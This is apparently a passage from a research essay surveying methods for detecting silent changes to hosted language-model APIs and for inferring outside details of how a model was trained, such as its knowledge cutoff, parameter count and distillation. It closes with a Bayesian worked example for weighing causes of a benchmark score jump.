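Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. OpenAI's API offered the two versions as separately dated snapshots, so the study measured how much a known update had changed the service rather than detecting an undisclosed one.

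The first version of the paper had used only 500 numbers, all prime. GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A reply titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the correct answer was always yes. It tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that neither version could do the task and only the guess had changed.

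Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures of 84.0% for March and 51.1% for June. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it got about half of them right. The March version got 97.6% of the primes and about 70% of the composites right, so it still looks competent on this test.

The two tests may disagree about the March version because they used different composites. The critics left out those with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit, calling a number composite if it was even or ended in 5 and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version's 84.0% is therefore not evidence that it had a deeper skill that GPT-4 later lost.

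The two versions did behave differently, though. When told to think step by step, the March version gave answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version's averaged 4. Removing that instruction lowered the March version's accuracy to 59.6% but hardly changed the June version's.

Something similar happened with code. The share of GPT-4's programs for 50 problems that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

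The critics distinguish capability, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining, from behaviour, which developers regularly alter by fine-tuning. They accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because a prompt or program that used to work may stop working.

### What repeated benchmarking can detect

Repeating a benchmark is a good way to show that a change matters for a particular task. Anyone who ran GPT-4's code automatically would have noticed a change this way, even if they couldn't tell from the score that formatting was the cause. Small changes are much harder to detect, because a model's score also varies between runs.

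In Miller's earlier example of a 500-question test, that variation had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so two runs of an unchanged model would differ by more than 5 points about one time in 20. To distinguish a one-point drop from this variation, an evaluator would have to average about 25 runs from before the change and 25 from after, or 25,000 answers in all. A lower temperature would reduce the number of runs needed.

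A total score can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. In an opinion survey that Chen and colleagues gave to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, the share of questions answered rose only from 94.3% to 96.7%, but 27% of the model's opinions changed. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

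Cost also limits repeated testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five hosted models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is about $365 a year for each model, which is affordable for one model but expensive for hundreds.

### Comparing two samples of text

Checking only whether a model has changed doesn't require grading its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only the text that the model returns. They send the same prompts to two services, or to one service at two times, and test whether the two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution.

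Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To calculate it, they first count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Then they combine the average counts:

MMD = (matches within sample 1) + (matches within sample 2) − 2 × (matches between the samples)

Suppose two answers from March agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from June. If a March answer and a June answer also agree at 20 on average, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. If they agree at only 14, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14, or 12. To judge whether a value this large could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large.

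With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected the typical distortion 77.4% of the time. The distortions included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code by examining its continuations of Wikipedia passages, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of the new training.

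Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit on a single set of prompts cost at most a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Because the researchers compared each endpoint with Meta's weights rather than with its own earlier output, this doesn't show that those endpoints had changed over time.

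Other researchers have found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its chance of detecting quantisation in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The MMD could also be large between two copies of the same model running on different software. Gao and colleagues would count this as a successful detection because the outputs differ, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the weights changed.

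*AgentProv* (2026) later applied the same statistic to agents. It compares how often a model chooses each available tool in a set of prepared situations, rather than the model's wording.

### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These carry more information than the chosen token alone. For example, a token's probability can drop from 60% to 55% without visibly changing most answers.

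Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. The values fluctuate even for an unchanged model, partly because a server processes each request together with others. The researchers therefore average several readings for each token and calculate:

S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability at time 1 − mean log probability at time 2|

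If three tokens' averages move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, S is 0.2. As before, shuffling the readings between the two periods shows how large S could be by chance.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes that ranged from drastic to tiny. They scored each method by its AUROC, as in the contamination experiments, but here for telling changed models from unchanged ones. The benchmark in this comparison was 100 algebra questions, and they compared accuracy question by question, which is more sensitive than comparing totals. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices:

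| Method | Overall AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The benchmark did better overall than its reputation might suggest, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of log-probability tracking. But log-probability tracking was better at detecting small changes. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, the benchmark detected the change reliably only if at least about one weight in 16 was missing. Log-probability tracking still detected it with one in 1,024 missing.

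The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make checks harder unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check more expensive.

The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

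Those counts probably miss many small changes. The researchers couldn't confirm which alarms were real, so they used a strict rule and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier alarms, two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

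### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity from the output text alone. They looked for border inputs, prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied, so a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

The effect depends on temperature. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of the first is:

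p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the first token's lead in the model's internal scores, and T is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are tied, so d is 0 and p is 50%, and an update then gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to only 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to more than 99.99%. If the first token had already led by 1, the same update would be undetectable at the low temperature, because p would be practically 100% before and after.

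The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit for a tied prompt and vanishes for any other. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and processing noise make them common in practice.

The researchers find border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. They take 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. For each later check, they take three new answers per prompt and measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now produces only one, the distance is 0.5. With three answers, an unchanged model would average about 0.25 by chance, so the method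 needs several prompts or repeated checks.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with border inputs would cost about $2.20 a year for an AUROC of 0.9. Even an improved version of model equality testing at temperature zero needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because an outsider can't see the first token.

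In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. One had a public explanation. Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company had announced this, but a program that kept using the old name would have received the new model's answers. The benchmark score of "Mistral-7B" on that service could therefore have jumped without any training.

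### When users noticed first

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. According to Willison (2025), the company reported bugs that had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, then announced in September that it had fixed other bugs. Those had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and some to Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later listed Claude Opus 3 as affected too.

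Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) then gave a full account:

- From 5 August, the company misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. A few users who wrote in English got Thai characters in the middle of an answer.
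- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug, which could discard the most probable token.

The users were right that something had gone wrong. Some had also accused Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose, but the company said it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load. If its account is correct, the model's weights did not change.

The misrouting led to contradictory complaints, which turned out to be a clue. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that time had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once that happened, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

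Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would keep benchmark scores up. The cheaper tests might not have done much better. A border-input check sends 15 requests, so at a misrouting rate of 0.8% it would have had only about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. A test that checks only the first token would miss a stray Thai word later in the answer.

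Complaints about Claude Code returned in spring 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) covered them on 14 April, and Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later that month. The company again found three causes, this time all in its products, including Claude Code, and the API was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms.

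One cause was a change to the effort level, which the company reversed on 7 April, according to AllMind's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Another was a bug in how the tool cleared the model's earlier reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the tool was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third was a change to the prompt. In this case a benchmark did help to find the fault, and the company withdrew the change on 20 April after an evaluation showed a 3% drop.

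A user could easily have mistaken the forgetfulness for a sign of a weaker model. Someone monitoring the API during those weeks should have found no related change, and could have concluded that the fault was in the software around the model.

Other complaints may not reflect a real change. In 2023, many users believed OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* mentions another explanation, popular among sceptics, that people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it. When there is a real fault, the public explanation usually comes from the company that caused it, and outsiders can check only parts of that explanation.

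### From a detected change to its cause

All three statistical tests can show that outputs have changed, but none identifies the cause. Chauvin and colleagues say so explicitly, and argue that users should be told about any systematic change, whatever its source. For an outsider who wants to explain a score jump, the source matters a great deal, and some further measurements can narrow it down:

| Possible cause | Useful measurement |
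|---|---|
| A different model, or new fine-tuning | Compare the new outputs with those of likely replacements |
| Quantisation | Run the public weights at several levels of precision and see which matches |
| New hardware or serving software | Check whether other hosts of the same model changed too |
| A new system prompt | Send the same short message and see whether the number of input tokens rose |
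| Routing | Repeat one request many times, from several accounts, and look for two distinct groups of answers |
| A new default reasoning effort | Set the effort explicitly and compare the number of reasoning tokens |

A system prompt is the hidden text that a company puts before each user's message. Editing it can change a model's behaviour within minutes. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Counting input tokens would reveal such a change only if the new prompt had a different length and the provider included the system prompt in the count.

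Model equality testing can help identify a replacement because the MMD also measures how much two models' outputs differ. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models from the same family usually produced similar text, but the test could still distinguish almost any two models. The main exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, which the test told apart about three-quarters of the time.

This could settle one of the open cases from the border-input study. Two hosting companies' versions of DeepSeek-V3-0324 changed around the time Together AI redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1. If those two companies also redirected requests to V3.1, their new outputs should match those of a known copy of it.

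Public weights make this much easier. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the evaluator runs a trusted copy of the model and checks where the service's tokens rank among the copy's own predictions. If the service uses the same model with the same settings, the ranks should be spread evenly. A change at only one host suggests that the host caused it, and a difference that disappears when the evaluator quantises the trusted copy suggests that the service is running a quantised model.

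An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model, only the outputs they saved earlier. They can still rule out a new default effort level by setting the level themselves, and they can look for signs of routing. But fine-tuning, quantisation and a rewritten system prompt can all shift the same probabilities, and these shifts alone may not be enough to distinguish them. Evidence of new pretraining requires other tests. The size of the shift is not a reliable sign of its cause, because a single new sentence in a system prompt may change the outputs more than a short round of training.

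The tests are more useful for ruling out a change. In the border-input study, setting up the monitoring cost less than half a cent per endpoint, so an evaluator can easily run a check before and after every benchmark. If a model's score rises ten points between two evaluations but its answers to the border inputs stay the same, the evaluator has good reason to think the model itself didn't change, and should look for the cause in the scaffold, the token budget or the test.

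## What kind of training change can be inferred from outside?

An outsider who has good reason to think that a model's weights changed can try to work out what the developer did. More recent training data, a larger network, reinforcement learning and training on another model's answers may each leave traces in what a model knows and how it responds. But inferring the cause from any of these traces requires a further assumption, and researchers have checked some of these assumptions much better than others.

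### Later training data

If a model can answer questions about more recent events than its predecessor could, without searching the web, it was probably trained on later text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tests where a model's knowledge ends, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. The questions are ones that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the correct one.

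The grades are noisy, so the researchers use a changepoint algorithm called PELT, which looks for dates at which the average shifts abruptly. It divides the series into segments and minimises a total of this kind:

total = squared error around each segment's average + β × number of breaks

The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. Suppose 100 questions before some date average 1.5 and 100 after it average 0.1. Splitting the series at that date reduces the squared error by 98. If the averages were 1.5 and 1.3, the split would reduce it by only 2, and the algorithm would probably not add a break.

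For some models, the result closely matches the developer's declared cutoff. Grok-4 averages about 1.7 until a break in November 2024, the cutoff xAI gives. Asking the model directly is much less accurate. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

### When the stated cutoff isn't the effective one

OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but Pęzik and colleagues find the break in September 2023. The training data may well run to mid-2024 but contain little about the final months.

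On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, Claude Opus 4.5's average score fades from 1.50 for events of December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.14 for May. The algorithm puts the break in January, while Anthropic gives August as the cutoff. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so data collected in August will contain far more about the previous year than about July.

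*Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found another reason for such gaps. It estimated "effective cutoffs" from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it traced the mismatch to outdated material in web crawls and failures to remove duplicates. A model trained on a recent crawl may therefore know a subject mostly as it stood years earlier. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it works mainly on open models.

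Many models have more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 has one in February 2023 and another in December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of its initial pretraining. But 13 of the 35 models they list, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all stopped collecting data in the same month. Perhaps the questions get harder at that point, or the web covers those events less thoroughly.

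Refusals can also move a break. Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. If a developer trained a model to decline such questions, the model's knowledge would appear to end in December 2024, even if its training data included later news. The opposite error, in which a model appears to know about events after its cutoff, is smaller. A model that answered questions about such events instead of declining still got full marks on 7.9% of them, through lucky guesses or grading mistakes.

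If a new model's last break comes well after its predecessor's, and neither model refuses much, the developer has almost certainly added data. The developer could have pretrained a model from scratch or briefly trained an existing one further on recent text, and neither necessarily explains the higher benchmark score. We can infer less from an unchanged cutoff, because a developer can train an entirely new network on an old dataset.

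### Training compute from benchmark scores

A developer may also have used more computation in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often don't report training compute in a straightforward way, so Epoch has to estimate it. If benchmark scores rise predictably with compute, an outside observer could estimate a model's training compute from its scores.

Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, once compute exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. The slope on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, is about 17 points, with much more noise. In reverse, the GPQA slope gives:

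ratio of compute = 10^(difference in score/12)

A model that scores 12 points higher than another would have used ten times the compute, and one that scores 6 points higher would have used about three times as much.

Even if the trend were perfect, the compute estimate would be rough. With GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of about 6.4 points either way, which corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in compute. Epoch found that scores varied by 6 points across prompts and temperatures, which could add another factor of three.

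A worse problem is that the trend shifts over time. Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 do better than older ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured the drift for models with the same number of parameters and found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month. That is about 24 points a year, which under the formula above would imply a hundredfold increase in compute. Part of the drift may reflect real extra compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text, but a hundredfold increase every year is hard to believe.

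Better algorithms and distillation can account for much of the rest. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student benefits from compute that isn't counted as its own. Estimates of the combined effect vary widely. A forum post titled *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to reach a given level may fall 60-fold in a year, while one commenter replied that 60-fold is too high but threefold is too low. At Denain's slope, a threefold fall would add about 6 points a year and a 60-fold fall about 21. An outsider who sees a model gain 20 points on its year-old predecessor therefore can't tell whether the developer used any more compute.

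### Size from remembered texts

How much a model has memorized may be a better guide to its size than how well it reasons. A model has to store facts and quotations in its weights, and a better method of reasoning won't supply the year an obscure museum opened.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible. The model sees fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and has to give the next word. The method assumes that every large training set contains these texts in similar amounts, so that differences in recall come mostly from size. Nikolić combines the results into one number, z, chosen so that it separates the models as widely as possible. For 19 open models of known size, the best fit was:

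parameters (in billions) = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

A model with a z of 2 would have about 142 billion parameters, and raising z by 1.1 doubles the estimate. To test the method, Nikolić left out each model in turn, refitted the curve on the other 18 and predicted the missing model's size. All 19 predictions fell within a factor of two of the true size.

Those were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights at a time. For these, Nikolić claims only a minimum size. The minimum held for all 16 open mixtures tested, although it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. This is encouraging, but a method that failed one time in ten would still succeed on all 16 about 19% of the time.

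The method can also compare two models directly. Across all pairs of the 19 dense models, it was right about 91% of the time when it classified one model as larger than the other. This comparison may be the most useful version of the method for explaining a jump, because the outsider mainly wants to know whether the new model is bigger than the old one.

### Size from obscure facts

Li asks 1,400 questions, in seven levels of obscurity, about facts that few people write about, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 points to the score. When Li left out one model at a time, 72% of the size estimates were within a factor of two and 86% were within a factor of three.

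Unlike GPQA scores, these scores hardly change over time. At a fixed model size, they rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A new reasoning method should therefore affect this estimate much less than it would an estimate of compute.

The results for closed models are still very uncertain. Li estimates that GPT-5.4 has about 1.1 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 about 4.7 trillion, and interprets the difference as a real increase in scale. Each estimate has a 90% range of a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. If the two errors were independent, the ratio between the models' sizes could be anywhere from slightly below 1 to more than 20. The errors are probably partly shared because both models come from one company, and this would narrow the range, but it can't be established from the scores alone that GPT-5.5 is larger.

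Scoring choices also have a large effect on the estimates. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro has about 10.3 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the paper's scoring didn't match its description and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Their corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li then dropped the penalty and cleaned up the questions, and the revised estimate is 5.3 trillion.

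Refusals cause the clearest failures of inference. Li's scale puts Claude Opus at 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6, 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models, since refusing scores the same as not knowing the answer. An outsider who ignored this would infer that Opus 4.8 is less than a fifth the size of 4.6.

The two methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders by size. Nikolić estimates that Claude Sonnet 4 has at least 405 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 at least 111 billion. Li estimates GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion, and Sonnet 4's score of 51.1% would correspond to only about 50 billion. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one of the harder levels, which probably explains most of its low score. GPT-4.1 may do badly on famous texts because it is a mixture of experts or because OpenAI discouraged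 it from reciting them.

Refusals and reluctance to recite only lower an estimate, but the higher figure could still be too high because Li's method can also overestimate. It put NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall of scholarly references depends on both the model's size and how often the topic appears in its training data. A developer could raise a model's score on obscure facts by training it on more text about obscure subjects, without making it larger.

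Distillation might have a similar effect. In the discussion of Sturb and LawrenceC's critique, one reader wondered whether a distilled model would look larger than it is. Another replied that it should look about the same as a small model trained for a very long time, because distillation doesn't give it more room to store facts. Both thought open models could settle the question.

### Reasoning training or a stronger base?

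A model can improve at mathematics because reinforcement learning taught it to write out better chains of reasoning, or because the underlying network can do more before it writes anything. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by requiring the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has measured models' mathematical ability this way.

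The comparison needs both the old and the new model, each tested with and without written reasoning. The figures below are invented and show two different successors to one model:

| | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% |
| Successor A | 32% | 75% |
| Successor B | 48% | 70% |

Successor A gains 25 points when it can reason in writing and only 2 when it can't, which suggests that its developer mainly improved its written reasoning. Successor B gains about as much either way. Its network seems better at solving problems without writing out the steps, as one would expect from a larger model or better pretraining.

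But more accurate immediate answers don't prove that the developer pretrained a new base model. Fine-tuning on problems paired with short answers could teach a model to skip steps it used to write down. Reinforcement learning on long solutions might also improve its short ones. And a model that has memorised a problem can answer it immediately, so the evaluator needs new problems. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out a new base either, because a better base may still be unable to solve a ten-step problem without writing out the steps. Problems with different numbers of steps would help, since a modest improvement should appear first on those that need only two or three.

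The evaluator also has to make sure the model isn't reasoning. Nikolić left out Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series because users can't turn off reasoning in those models. Even with reasoning turned off, a model may work through the problem in its visible answer, so the evaluator should limit the length of replies and discard any that show working.

Thinking mode affects tests of memory as well. Li compared 30 pairs of models with thinking mode off and on. Thinking added 2.3 points to the obscure-fact score on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Li's scale, a gain of 17.3 points makes a model look about 12 times as large. Size comparisons between an old and a new model should therefore use the same mode for both.

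### Training on another model's outputs

A sudden improvement may also come from distillation. A similar writing style is poor evidence of this, though outsiders often suspect it when a new model has the same frequent phrases and layout as an established one. The two developers may have used the same public collection of chat answers, or rewarded the same kind of politeness.

Style can also change sharply within one company's models. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed to answer a very obscure question correctly, they gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance 98 to 99% of the time. The small GPT-5 models did so only 3 to 4% of the time.

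Tests that recognise a model from its outputs have a narrower use. Li cites LLMmap, which identifies with more than 95% accuracy which of 42 known model versions is behind an API. This can expose a company that resells someone else's model under its own name, but it doesn't show whether an unlisted model learned from a listed one.

Shared mistakes are more revealing. There is one right answer to an obscure question but there are many wrong ones, so two unrelated models should rarely make the same error. Li takes the questions that both models got wrong, leaving out refusals, and calculates:

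similarity = identical wrong answers/questions both answered wrongly

Pairs of models from different companies with at least ten shared failures have a median score of 0 and a mean of 0.02. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro score 0.56. Li treats a score of 0.30 or more as a sign that two models share the same underlying weights, and a score of 0.10 to 0.30 as a sign of a common ancestor or distillation. Below 0.10, Li assumes that the developer retrained the model.

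Some results fit what is known from other sources. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 score 0.89, and Anthropic described 4.1 as a post-training update. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 score 0.23, which suggests further training of a common base. Pęzik and colleagues' tests found that both models' knowledge ends in July 2024, which is consistent with this.

Many of the other verdicts are based on very few questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shared no wrong answers in 15 chances, so Li classes 4.7 as retrained. But if their true similarity were 0.15, well inside the range for a common ancestor, they would still share none about 9% of the time. Li calls the individual verdicts suggestive and notes that nobody outside the companies can confirm them.

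False positives are a bigger problem for anyone accusing a developer of copying. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies. Even if unrelated models crossed the threshold only once in a thousand comparisons, that would produce about 14 false alarms. GPT-5 and Grok-4 score 0.38 (8 matching errors out of 21), which Li doesn't consider enough to rule out an innocent explanation.

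Two models can share an error for innocent reasons. Both may have been trained on the same mistake from the web. Models guess freely at founding years, and two guessed years can match more easily than two invented names. The reference answer to a question may also be wrong, so that two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. Li's audit found and corrected some such questions.

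A match can also point to the wrong teacher. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appears to be related to many other companies' models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li attributes this to many developers using it in 2024 to generate training data. Two models that learned from such data could resemble each other without either having learned from the other. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 resembles GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max, with similarities of 0.36 to 0.50, which suggests a mixture of sources. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't show which model was the teacher.

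Other researchers have built tests for distillation. According to Li, one by Shi and colleagues (2025) needs the suspected student's weights and access to the teacher's API. Another uses patterns in how a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to its experts, and reports more than 94% accuracy, including in a version for black-box access. That figure doesn't give the false positive rate, which matters because, as with automated audits, false positives can make up a large share of flagged cases when real cases are rare. If the test were wrong 6% of the time for both distilled and independent models, and one suspected pair in ten were a real case, more than a third of the pairs it flagged would be false positives.

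### Which inferences have researchers checked best?

The best evidence for these methods comes from models whose training is public. The table grades each inference by that evidence, starting with the best supported. The grades apply to open models. Inferences about closed models are less certain because developers may have trained them to refuse or to avoid reciting texts.

| Inference | Published check | Support |
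|---|---|---|
| One model is larger than another, from famous texts | About 91% of "larger" verdicts correct among 19 dense models (Nikolić) | Strong |
| A model has at least a certain size, from famous texts | Held for all 16 open mixtures of experts (Nikolić) | Fairly strong |
| Approximate size, from obscure facts | 86% of 93 open models within a factor of three (Li) | Moderate; refusals can ruin it |
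| Later training data, from dated events | Close to declared cutoffs for some models, many months off for others (Pęzik and colleagues) | Moderate for the last break, weak for earlier ones |
| Same weights or a common ancestor, from shared errors | Agrees with a few documented updates; no published error rate (Li) | Limited |
| More training compute, from benchmark scores | Scores follow estimated compute, but newer models beat the trend (Denain) | Weak |
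| Distillation from a particular model, from shared errors | Several matches with more than one plausible source (Li) | Weak |
| Reasoning training or a stronger base, from immediate answers | Thinking on and off compared in 30 pairs, which doesn't test the cause of a gain (Li) | Mostly an argument from how models work |

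## How should an evaluator weigh the explanations that remain?

Most of the tests described so far make some explanations for a score jump less likely without ruling them out. An evaluator who has run several therefore needs a way to combine the results. Bayes' rule offers one. The evaluator gives each explanation a starting probability, called a prior, and then estimates how probable each test result would be if that explanation were true, which is called the likelihood. The rule combines them:

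new probability = (prior × likelihood)/(sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

### Two tests of an invented jump

In this invented case, a new model scores 12 points higher than its predecessor on a coding benchmark, and the evaluator has already ruled out chance and a change to the test. The evaluator assigns prior probabilities to the four remaining explanations: 0.5 to a broad gain in capability, 0.2 to a change in elicitation, 0.2 to exposure to the test during training, and 0.1 to answer retrieval.

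The evaluator first runs both models on a held-out test and finds no gain. A broad gain should nearly always show up on new questions, so the likelihood of this result under that explanation is only 0.1. Better elicitation usually helps on new questions too, but a scaffold tuned to one benchmark may not help on another, so the likelihood under better elicitation is 0.3. The likelihood is 0.8 under both exposure and retrieval, because the model hasn't seen the new answers and has no easy way to find them.

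The evaluator multiplies each prior by its likelihood to get 0.05, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.08, then divides each product by their sum, 0.35, to get the new probabilities. The evaluator then reruns the original benchmark in a sealed environment, and the gain remains. This result has a likelihood of 0.1 under retrieval and 0.9 under every other explanation.

| Explanation | Prior | After the held-out test | After the sealed rerun |
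|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capability gain | 50% | 14% | 18% |
| Elicitation change | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Exposure to the test | 20% | 46% | 57% |
| Answer retrieval | 10% | 23% | 3% |

Exposure is now the leading explanation, but it is still not much more likely than all the others combined. The sealed rerun nearly ruled out retrieval but did not distinguish between the other three, whose probabilities rose only because retrieval's fell.

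### How the priors move the answer

Two evaluators who agree about the tests can still disagree about the cause. One who trusts the developer might start with 80% for a broad gain, 10% for elicitation and 5% each for exposure and retrieval. The same two results would lower the probability of a broad gain to 52% and raise that of exposure to 26%. A suspicious evaluator who started with 20% for a broad gain, 20% for elicitation, 50% for exposure and 10% for retrieval would end with 82% for exposure and 4% for a broad gain.

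Together, the two results are eight times as probable under exposure (0.8 × 0.9) as under a broad gain (0.1 × 0.9), so readers should multiply their odds of exposure against a broad gain by eight, whatever their priors. An evaluator who publishes the likelihoods lets readers start from their own priors.

Good priors are hard to find. Nobody keeps a register of score jumps and their causes. People found the known cases, such as Poolside's, because they had a reason to look, so counting those cases would probably exaggerate how often jumps come from loopholes. Facts about the benchmark are more useful. If its questions appeared after the developer finished training, the prior for exposure should be near zero. The prior for retrieval should also be near zero if the original test ran without network access or leftover answers.

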